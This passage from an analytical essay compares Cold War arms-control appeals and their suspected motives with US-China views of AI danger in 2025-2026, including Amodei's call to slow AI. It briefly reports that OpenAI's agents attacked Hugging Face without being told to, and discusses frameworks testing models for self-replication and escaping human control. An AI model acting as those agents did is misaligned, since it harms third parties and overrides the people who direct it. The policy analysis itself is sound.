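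Lodge's question was a good one, but the veto is weaker evidence than he said. The zone would have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors while the flights continued. A government that sincerely feared the bombers could still have thought this a bad trade, especially if it relied on secrecy to hide how weak its own forces were.

The American proposal was also partly a manoeuvre. Dulles told Lodge that the Soviets were launching "a new major propaganda theme" and that he wanted to follow their defeat with some positive action, according to the State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Lodge and John Foster Dulles*. He then told the deputy defense secretary that he was sure Moscow would veto the proposal and that this "will put us in the position we want to be in", according to the State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Quarles and John Foster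 Dulles*. When some of Lodge's staff objected to provoking a veto, Lodge answered that the proposal was good enough to justify the risk. The State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Lodge and John Foster Dulles* from the following days shows that he and Dulles agreed not to present it as propaganda.

Even so, Washington would probably have gone ahead if Moscow had accepted. Western governments had already proposed such a zone in August 1957, and the Defense Department supported it. The State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Lodge and John Foster Dulles* also includes another call, in which Dulles told Lodge he had told others that he was making the offer "in the spirit of wanting to get something done". Dulles could have wanted the zone and still been pleased to see Moscow refuse it.

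### The test moratorium and fallout

On 31 March 1958, less than three weeks before the complaint about bombers, the Soviet Union announced that it was suspending nuclear tests and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one in the Pacific. Eisenhower pointed out in his reply that the Soviet tests had been "of unprecedented intensity", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange.

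The timing mattered a great deal because the halt might not have lasted a full year. If each country ran one test series a year, the Soviet Union in early spring and the United States in summer, both would have missed one series in a joint halt of exactly a year from 31 March, but only the United States would have missed one if the agreement had broken down after six months. In fact the Americans went ahead with their series, and the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September.

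American officials had expected the announcement. Shortly before it, Lodge warned Dulles that the Americans were likely to "get scooped" and suggested promising to stop testing after their next series, according to the State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Lodge and John Foster Dulles*. Officials had also drafted a proposal to suspend testing and then dropped it, as the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* collection shows. The Americans had therefore considered making the same kind of appeal with the timing reversed.

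The danger from fallout was real, though scientists disagreed about its size. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Smaller amounts spread around the world. One component, strontium-90, behaves like calcium in the body, so it passes through milk into children's bones. In August 1958 the UN's scientific committee on radiation reported that even the smallest doses might cause genetic harm.

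Edward Teller, who had helped develop the American hydrogen bomb, compared the risk from worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight. Andrei Sakharov, who had done similar work for the Soviet Union, estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would harm about 10,000 people, mostly over thousands of years. He assumed that any dose, however small, could do damage. These claims conflict less than they seem to. If fallout gives each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, hardly anyone needs to worry about their own risk, but among three billion people it would cause 30,000 deaths.

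Khrushchev approved the publication of Sakharov's work, which suited Soviet policy in 1958. The Soviet appeal thus drew on an honest scientist's warning. When Soviet tests resumed, Sakharov opposed them, but his objections no longer suited the government and Khrushchev ignored them.

American officials distrusted the offer but studied a test halt anyway. A working group of scientists and officials had been asking whether the United States could detect secret tests and what each country would lose technically by stopping, according to the State Department's notes on its report. Neither answer depended on Khrushchev's sincerity. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and agreed that monitoring was feasible, though they were too optimistic about detecting small underground explosions. The United States then offered to stop testing for a year. By November all three nuclear powers had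 stopped, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

### China and the 1963 treaty

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. President Kennedy presented the treaty to Americans partly as a way to protect children from fallout.

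China had already denounced the test ban treaty as a "big fraud". It said the three powers wanted to preserve their nuclear monopoly while improving their own weapons, and that the honest remedy was to abolish nuclear weapons altogether. The three powers had carried out hundreds of tests between them and could manage with underground ones, but China had not yet tested a bomb, and a first test is simpler to carry out above ground.

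American records support much of this suspicion. Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the treaty and told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action to do so. Khrushchev showed little interest. But Beijing had its own reason to distrust Soviet motives, because in 1959 Moscow had withheld a sample bomb it had promised to China, citing the test ban negotiations.

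Stopping China was one motive among several. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted to show that they could reach an agreement, and public worry about fallout had been growing for years. The accusation also suited China, which was preparing for its first nuclear test and competing with Moscow to lead the communist world.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty failed to preserve a monopoly on nuclear weapons because it bound only the countries that joined it, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. China was right that the treaty would not end the arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after it than before. But they moved nearly all of their tests underground, which prevented most new fallout. People in China benefited too, even though some of those who arranged the treaty were trying to keep China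 from getting the bomb.

### Strategic stability in the START talks

In the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted strategic stability. The American theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had argued in 1961 that each side should be able to survive an attack and strike back, so that neither would feel it had to fire first. The two governments disagreed about which weapons threatened that stability.

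If an attacker must use two warheads to destroy a missile in a fixed silo, the attacker comes out eight warheads ahead when the missile carries ten, but one behind when it carries only one. Silo-based missiles with many warheads are therefore tempting targets, and in a crisis their owner may want to fire them before losing them.

The Soviet Union depended on land-based intercontinental missiles far more than the United States did. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that these missiles carried 75 percent of Soviet strategic warheads, compared with 24 percent of American ones. Half the American warheads were on submarines, which are much harder to find. A rule aimed at land-based missiles would therefore weaken Soviet forces much more than American ones, even if it applied equally to both.

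*Negotiating Primacy* argues that the Reagan administration exploited this difference. In 1982, facing large anti-nuclear movements, Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted a dramatic proposal to put the president "on the side of the Angels". Reagan then offered deep cuts that fell mainly on land-based missiles. A Soviet general complained that the Americans had discovered a new concept of stability, "namely, Soviet heavy missiles". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made much the same point when he told Reagan in private that "We want to affect their force structure."

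Mobile missiles are the best evidence that Washington's public argument differed from its private one. They are hard to find and destroy, so by the logic of stability Washington should have welcomed them. Instead it proposed banning them, saying publicly that they were difficult to count. Privately, American officials admitted that mobile missiles might survive an attack much better than those in silos, and objected that the United States had no effective way to target them.

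The rules for counting weapons on bombers also favoured the United States. An American B-52 could carry 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, but the treaty counted only 10 for each of the first 150 bombers. The Americans could thus deploy 3,000 missiles and have only 1,500 count towards the limit. A similar rule covered 180 Soviet bombers, which could carry 16 missiles each but counted as 8. But the Soviet Union could afford fewer missiles, and a Soviet analysis expected it to deploy only about 1,600, a little over half the American number.

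By the time Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the treaty in July 1991, the Soviet Union had agreed to halve its heaviest missiles from 308 to 154 and had dropped its demand for new limits on missile defence. *Negotiating Primacy* compares the outcome on five main issues with the two sides' positions in 1985. The United States won three, the Soviet Union won the right to keep mobile missiles, and the compromise on sea-launched cruise missiles was closer to the American position.

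Most historians have seen START more favourably, as the article acknowledges. It was the first treaty to make large cuts in both countries' long-range nuclear forces, which earlier agreements had mostly frozen. Many American and Russian specialists also think the talks gave the two sides a better shared understanding of stability. In his history of arms control, Michael Krepon places START in the most successful period of arms control.

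There is a good case for this reading. Heavy missiles in silos created a reason to fire early, whoever benefited from pointing it out. Soviet foreign ministry experts agreed, and supported the concessions because they wanted to move towards missiles that could survive an attack. Gorbachev knew he was giving up more than he received, and complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". But he thought small advantages meant nothing when either country could destroy the other, and he needed to spend less on weapons and, later, to get Western financial help.

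Moscow had also used the language of stability competitively. It used this language more actively in 1983 as part of its campaign against Reagan's missile defence programme, and its opening position in 1985 would have banned the long-range cruise missiles in which the Americans led. *Negotiating Primacy* gives strong evidence of what American officials wanted. Its evidence on whether the treaty made war less likely is less decisive, because an agreement can remove some dangerous weapons and still leave one side's best ones in place.

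### Which suspicions were right

The table counts the Arctic proposal and the test moratorium separately, because in each case the listener suspected something different.

| Appeal | What the listener suspected | How far the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Washington wanted to keep its monopoly | In part: Truman meant to keep the bombs until the last stage, but completing the plan would have ended the monopoly |
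| Soviet complaint about bombers, 1958 | Moscow wanted propaganda and grounded bombers | Largely, though a Soviet misreading of the flights was a real danger |
| Arctic inspection, 1958 | Washington wanted propaganda | In part: Dulles welcomed a veto, but the offer was older than the dispute |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1958 | Moscow timed it to disrupt American tests | Probably, judging by the dates; fallout was harmful all the same |
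| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The nuclear powers wanted to keep China out | In part: Kennedy did, but he also wanted less fallout and better relations with Moscow |
| START, 1982–91 | Washington used "stability" to gain an advantage | Largely, though the treaty also cut weapons that made a first strike tempting |

Every suspicion was at least partly right, but that doesn't mean such suspicions usually are. These appeals are well known largely because they caused disputes, and warnings that both sides quietly accepted are less likely to be listed here. The evidence is also uneven because American records are much more open than Soviet or Chinese ones.

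## How far American and Chinese assessments of AI danger differ

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The same day, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

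Those remarks alone suggest that Beijing was the more worried government. Washington had seemed more worried at earlier talks in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised runaway AI and the Chinese treated it as an academic question. Much depends on who is speaking, because officials, companies, scientists and the public disagree within each country, and some scientists' views are closer to those of their foreign colleagues than to their own government's.

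### What the two governments have put on record

The Trump administration at first avoided the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues' *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). By May 2026 the administration wanted to discuss a danger with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described planned talks as "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to groups outside any government, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China by Beijing-based Concordia AI. In November he said the two countries expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed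 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

American officials still treat falling behind as the greatest danger. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 20 November Bessent called the technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His argument implies that even a smaller American lead would be dangerous.

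Chinese leaders have used graver language. According to AI Safety in China, Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven top Party leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that unchecked AI competition was a "gray rhino", a likely threat that people neglect. The next month the government put AI security incidents on the same emergency-planning list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April Xi told a Politburo study session that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take the emergency list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. The list is weaker evidence of how likely the authorities think a catastrophe is, since emergency planners list many things that may never happen.

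The most detailed official Chinese statement is the AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 by TC260, a standards committee that answers to China's internet regulator. In the second version, a year later, TC260 listed weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks and added "prevent loss of control" as a principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern there about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside an unchanged focus on information content. According to AI Safety in China, TC260 had published a third version by late September 2026, and the regulator had separately warned about loss of control and about dangers at the intersection of AI and biology.

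The framework is not binding. China's binding rules, which date from August 2023, require developers to register models that could sway public opinion and to show, among other things, that the models uphold core socialist values. The United States has no comprehensive national AI law, but since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. Judging only by these laws, a reader would conclude that China is concerned about speech, while California is concerned about catastrophic risks.

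### Companies and scientists

American developers publish a lot about catastrophic AI risks while trying to build the systems they warn about. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times described every major American AI company as racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people take to mean a model that can do any intellectual task a person can. Chinese companies, encouraged by the state, were focusing on putting AI into factories and services.

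Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release. Five more companies signed a new version of the pledge in July 2025, which also mentioned the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this phrase may refer to catastrophic misuse. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence but has not published the results.

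The nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a much more specific framework that same month. Under it, a developer tests a model for abilities such as cyber offence, helping make a biological weapon, or escaping human control. If the model comes near a "yellow line", the developer adds safeguards and oversight before proceeding. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and the developer may not proceed with a model that crosses it. One biological red line is making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, which developers can check for with standard tests of biological knowledge.

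The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework has much the same structure as American companies' safety policies. Its accompanying test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers self-replication by AI systems and collusion between them, which have little to do with policing speech. But the framework is only an example, and developers don't have to follow it.

Senior Chinese and American scientists agree more about the dangers of AI than the two countries' companies do. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has signed statements with Western researchers warning that misuse and loss of control could be catastrophic. In May 2026 CICIR, an old and respected Chinese foreign policy think tank, argued that loss of control could cause trouble in fields from nuclear weapons to finance. Because people choose whether to sign joint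 statements, the signatories' agreement doesn't show what a typical Chinese or American engineer thinks.

Yao also helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. CnAISDA started in February 2025 as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. It mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, which test new models, it does no testing of its own, although several members do. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order.

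Singer and colleagues think the experts in CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophe, and that the government backs them mostly because it wants a part in international discussions. If so, the association is good evidence that leading Chinese scientists are concerned, but much weaker evidence that the leadership is. It has at least given the scientists a platform. According to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, in July 2025 it hosted the first full session on AI safety at China's main AI conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse.

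### What surveys can show

Ordinary people in the two countries differ sharply about AI in general. In a 2024 poll by the company Ipsos, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The question didn't cover the danger of a system escaping control, which people who like AI products may still fear. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, discussed both public optimism and real anxiety about jobs.

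The survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers mentioned earlier asked about extremely bad outcomes, but its results combine answers from many countries, so they can't show whether researchers in China worry less than those in America. Even a breakdown by country would cover only researchers who publish at leading international conferences, who probably know each other's arguments better than most engineers or officials do.

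### What the comparative studies measured

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by senior scientists, company leaders and officials. For the Chinese side, they searched for the usual term for AGI, which led them to other terms, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They found the same fears in both countries. Scientists at Peking University had written that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. TC260 had told companies to be wary of any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself.

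However, Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate over how likely those risks are. Their search could have produced much the same quotations whether one in ten Chinese experts was worried or nine in ten.

Siddiqui and colleagues made a more systematic comparison, reading 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. They marked all 430 passages about a risk or a way of governing AI and graded how far the two countries agreed on each topic. Agreement was strong on the need for transparent and reliable systems, and at least moderate on every other major risk except privacy. Within the category of "dangerous capabilities", agreement varied. Documents from both countries covered chemical and biological weapons, though the American ones did so more often. The American documents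 also mentioned AI systems replicating themselves or evading human control far more often than the Chinese ones did.

The sample is unbalanced, which could create differences or hide them. American government bodies wrote 161 of the 189 American passages, or 85 percent, many of them in a single executive order of President Biden's that Trump has since revoked. Companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages. Some apparent differences between the two countries may therefore be differences between a government and an industry. Siddiqui and colleagues also collected the documents in April 2024, before China revised its framework. They sensibly left out international declarations, because a government has less reason to write for a foreign audience when it is instructing its own companies.

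### Which danger, and how soon

Siddiqui and colleagues illustrate the difference with hazardous chemicals. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, included them in its safety tests but classed them as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much an AI system would help someone make a weapon, beyond what they could already do with the internet. A model that recites a formula found in any textbook could fail the Chinese test and pass the American one, while a model that avoids forbidden content but helps someone work out why an experiment failed could do the opposite.

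That difference has since shrunk. Zhang and colleagues write that in November 2025 CAICT reported on 15 code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two of them high risk. One of CAICT's concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model, which is very close to the American question. CAICT updated its tests again in February 2026 and gave frontier risks much more attention, according to AI Safety in China.

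Statements from 2025 and 2026 suggest roughly these priorities.

| Danger | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Central for leading developers and many scientists, less so for the administration | An official principle since 2025 and a serious worry for senior scientists, but remote to many officials |
| Misuse by non-state groups | The administration's main subject for talks in May 2026 | In the official framework, and a danger that experts readily call shared |
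| Cyberattack | Urgent since spring 2026, partly as a threat from Chinese models | Important, especially for critical infrastructure |
| Social and political stability | A small part of the debate about catastrophe | The main concern of the binding rules |
| Falling behind | First for the administration | Also pressing, and closely tied to American chip restrictions |

American and Chinese delegations can discuss AI safety without discussing the same dangers. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant in unofficial dialogues says that when the subject was "AI safety", the Chinese side mostly raised existing problems such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while the Americans talked about future systems that might learn to deceive people or act without permission.

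The two sides also seem to expect the danger at different times. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese found American talk of loss of control "a bit abstract", because they were less convinced that AGI was coming and saw it as less relevant to how China was using AI. That is an American official's view, and some Chinese bodies take the danger seriously enough to plan for it. The World Internet Conference, which is close to China's internet regulator, has proposed international emergency measures such as suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment, according to AI Safety in China.

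Disagreement about when a danger will arrive can block a deal as easily as disagreement about how serious it is. Two governments may agree on how dangerous a system far cleverer than people would be, but the one that doesn't expect it for decades will see little reason to hold back now. A contingent agreement suits them well, because that government can promise restraint for a system it thinks is far off. Such an agreement would help much less if one government doubted that the system would be dangerous once built.

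### What Mythos and the summer's incidents changed

Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, can find flaws in software and quickly turn them into working attacks. Anthropic limited access to its own staff and a small group of trusted partners and vetted security researchers because most of the flaws the model had found still had no fix.

The US government changed its view quickly. Sullivan said that the Trump team had shown little interest in continuing his AI talks with China, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". On 24 April a Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing, and after the visit the two governments agreed to start a dialogue. Mythos had made it a concrete danger that anyone who got hold of such a model could hack at an expert level.

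China's cooperation had also become more useful. Geopolitechs reports that the American government's testing centre put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the best American models. If that is right, a criminal group that couldn't get a Mythos-class model from an American company might be able to get a comparable Chinese one about eight months later.

The effect on Beijing is harder to see. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that both governments were alarmed, and CICIR cited Mythos as an example of how fast the technology and its risks were growing. But Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", because they lacked the computing power to catch up. In terms of the acceptance condition, the same news could raise both p, the chance of disaster, and c, what a trailing state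 thinks it gives up by holding back, so a government could become more afraid of AI but less willing to slow down.

The summer's incidents bore more directly on loss of control, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without being told to. In September, American and Chinese officials held consultations on AI that the Chinese side called candid and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. They also agreed to a regular dialogue, which the American side calls the "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, according to Bessent, they agreed that a human should be involved before any major military operation.

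Much of this was under way before the incidents. American officials already wanted an emergency channel in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. China had made loss of control an official concern the previous autumn, so the regulator's warning in September 2026 repeated an existing concern. The incidents may have made both governments readier to act on positions they already held, but there is little sign that they led either government to sharply raise its estimate of the risk of loss of control.

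American and Chinese assessments of cyberattacks and misuse by non-state groups moved closer together, mostly because Washington changed its position. The two governments also now describe loss of control in more similar terms. But keeping a human in military decisions restricts how they use AI without limiting how capable they make it, and neither has agreed to slow AI development. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

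### Does publishing less mean worrying less?

Chinese companies and institutes have published less about catastrophic risk than American ones. This could be because China is less concerned, as people often infer, or because its researchers lack access to the most capable models or can't freely publish what they find.

The number of published danger tests can exaggerate the difference in diligence between American and Chinese developers. Researchers can only test the models they can use. Leading Chinese developers have far less money and computing power than their American rivals, and Mythos was closed to nearly everyone outside Anthropic. If American companies built ten highly capable models in a year and published danger tests for eight, while Chinese companies built two and published tests for one, the American total would be eight times as large, but the rates would be 80 and 50 percent.

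Chinese work on catastrophic risk grew as Chinese models improved, as would be expected if access were the main limit. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, showed that China could compete near the frontier, and the Shanghai framework followed within six months. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) added another set of tests for frontier risks. Concordia AI's slides on Chinese safety papers describe more attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse, with comparatively little work on interpreting the internal workings of frontier models. But the growth also followed Xi's call for early warning systems in April 2025, and Chinese researchers have good reason to follow official priorities, so the timing alone can't separate the effect of access from that of politics.

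China probably doesn't ban all discussion of AI danger, since Xi, the regulator and the state media all discuss losing control of AI. Limits on particular findings are more plausible. DeepSeek's unpublished tests are one example. Another is TC260's 2024 draft standard, which mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons. TC260 dropped the reference in a later draft, though it may simply have wanted a narrower standard. American companies also withhold some results, so secrecy can explain the difference in how much the two countries publish only if it is greater in China.

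Lower concern probably explains part of the difference too, especially among companies. A Chinese developer can test its own model for dangerous abilities and publish the results without Mythos. Lower concern is a poor explanation for the scientists, who have been warning about catastrophe for years. The evidence about the government is mixed. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes intense academic debate that seems to have had limited influence on policy, and Singer and colleagues think the leadership's immediate priority has been economic growth.

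How developers respond to bad test results would be better evidence of their concern than the number of papers. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on its risk monitor. The following month AI Safety in China reported that GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese model, was being released in stages. Holding back part of a release could reflect concern about danger, but companies also stage releases for commercial reasons.

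## How Beijing reads American calls to slow AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks the previous November in Woodside, California, where Xi had seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In its own summary, the Chinese side said it had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI, which supports the attendees' account of the turn to export controls.

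Jake Sullivan later said that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". In Peru that November, however, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That agreement ruled out one use of AI but left both countries free to build better systems, so neither risked falling behind by accepting it.

The Chinese delegates may honestly have thought runaway AI was a remote danger. Daniel Remler, who was in Geneva for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it has claimed. If he is right, the delegates may have been feigning doubt to bargain for looser chip controls.

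### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 is the fullest case of an American safety appeal that Beijing rejected, because he asked for restraint and for measures against China in the same text. By "pacing", Amodei meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. He did not ask them to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

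1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

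*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of coordination with China in the third step of Amodei's essay, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Amodei modelled this limit on the arms talks that produced the ABM Treaty, but the column's objection is that satellites can count missiles and cannot measure a rate of self-improvement. By the column's count, the essay has three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing data on AI incidents with Beijing.

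Stan reports that Amodei wanted Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, as well as ban sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he also wanted to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a better one, and urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) quotes him as expecting these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

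| What Amodei asked for | Who would hold back | Likely effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in AI companies | Anthropic at first, its competitors later | Small, unless evaluators delay a model |
| Limits agreed among companies in democracies | The United States and its allies | Narrows it if China keeps its pace |
| Limits agreed with China | Both countries | Keeps it about the same |
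| Controls on chips, smuggling and distillation | China | Widens it |

The controls would help the United States keep its lead while it slows down. Suppose the United States is 8 months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. If only American companies slow down by a third for two years, they make 16 months of progress while Chinese companies make 24, and the lead is gone. If controls slow China by a third as well, the lead stays at 8 months. If they slow it by half, the lead grows to 12.

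Someone who sincerely wanted a slowdown and also feared China getting ahead would have reason to ask for controls strong enough to preserve America's lead. Amodei asked for controls that would widen it. A Chinese official could believe everything he wrote about runaway AI and still see that he wanted China to fall further behind.

Anthropic had wanted the controls before Amodei called for a slowdown. Its article *2028*, published in May 2026, contrasts a future in which Washington tightens the controls and democracies hold a commanding lead with one in which it doesn't and Chinese companies catch up. The article cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

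In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States. He had also helped lead the American delegation in Geneva. Chinese diplomats who had heard him raise the dangers of AI there could easily conclude that American talk of safety had always been part of an effort to stay ahead. But three administrations had already backed export controls, so Anthropic hardly needed a safety scare to argue for them.

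### Replies from officials and state media

When asked about the essay on 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*. The Commerce Ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal post as though it were White House policy. The ministry was already in a dispute with Washington because the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation a few days earlier.

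Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, published his own essay that weekend. The Korea Times dates it to Saturday, the same day as Amodei's, while a later report from the American public broadcaster KPBS dates it to Sunday. A minister's essay probably takes more than a day to prepare, so Chen's is better evidence of what he already thought than of how he reacted to Amodei.

Chen accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. He warned that models like those of Anthropic and OpenAI could rapidly find software flaws and carry out complex hacks, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. He wrote that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political and ideological security. He called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to ABC News.

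Chen mostly described a danger to China from foreigners using AI, which is not a shared danger. A slowdown by American companies would still have eased that danger, so by Chen's own account China had something to gain from part of Amodei's proposal, even if it objected to the controls.

State newspapers were harsher than the ministries. In the editorial that called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", the Global Times said his true agenda was to curb China's AI, protect an American monopoly and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Amodei did openly ask for curbs on China's AI, but the exclusion charge is at least overstated, since he had also proposed several kinds of agreement with China.

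China Daily, another state newspaper, also suspected commercial motives. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had endorsed Amodei's essay, and the paper called this a coordinated play to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Like the Global Times, however, China Daily did not deny the danger, and it urged the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone.

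Some Western commentators made similar complaints. In June, three months before the Global Times editorial, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* applied the phrase to an earlier essay by Amodei. Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) accused him of agitating for an AI cold war and quoted him telling CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China".

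### The case for suspicion

If the danger comes from pushing AI towards and beyond human ability, the country whose companies are pushing hardest can do the most to reduce it. The Los Angeles Times noted that China would bring this argument to any talks, since American companies were the ones racing to build AGI. A government that truly feared the technology could slow its own companies first and then invite others to follow, but Washington had not done so. Amodei's one immediate commitment, to admit evaluators, set no fixed limit on how fast Anthropic could improve its models.

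The appeal also came with measures that would hurt only China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms and technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei admitted he needed China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead over it. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington was restricting China's access to computing power. Some forms of cooperation, such as a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons or an exchange of incident reports, don't require equal computing power. A joint slowdown is harder because it would leave China behind while the restrictions widened the gap.

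The timing also looks suspicious. Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when American companies were well ahead. By September 2026, Chinese models were perhaps eight months behind and often much cheaper to use. A sceptic could say that he saw a reason to pause only once American companies had competition.

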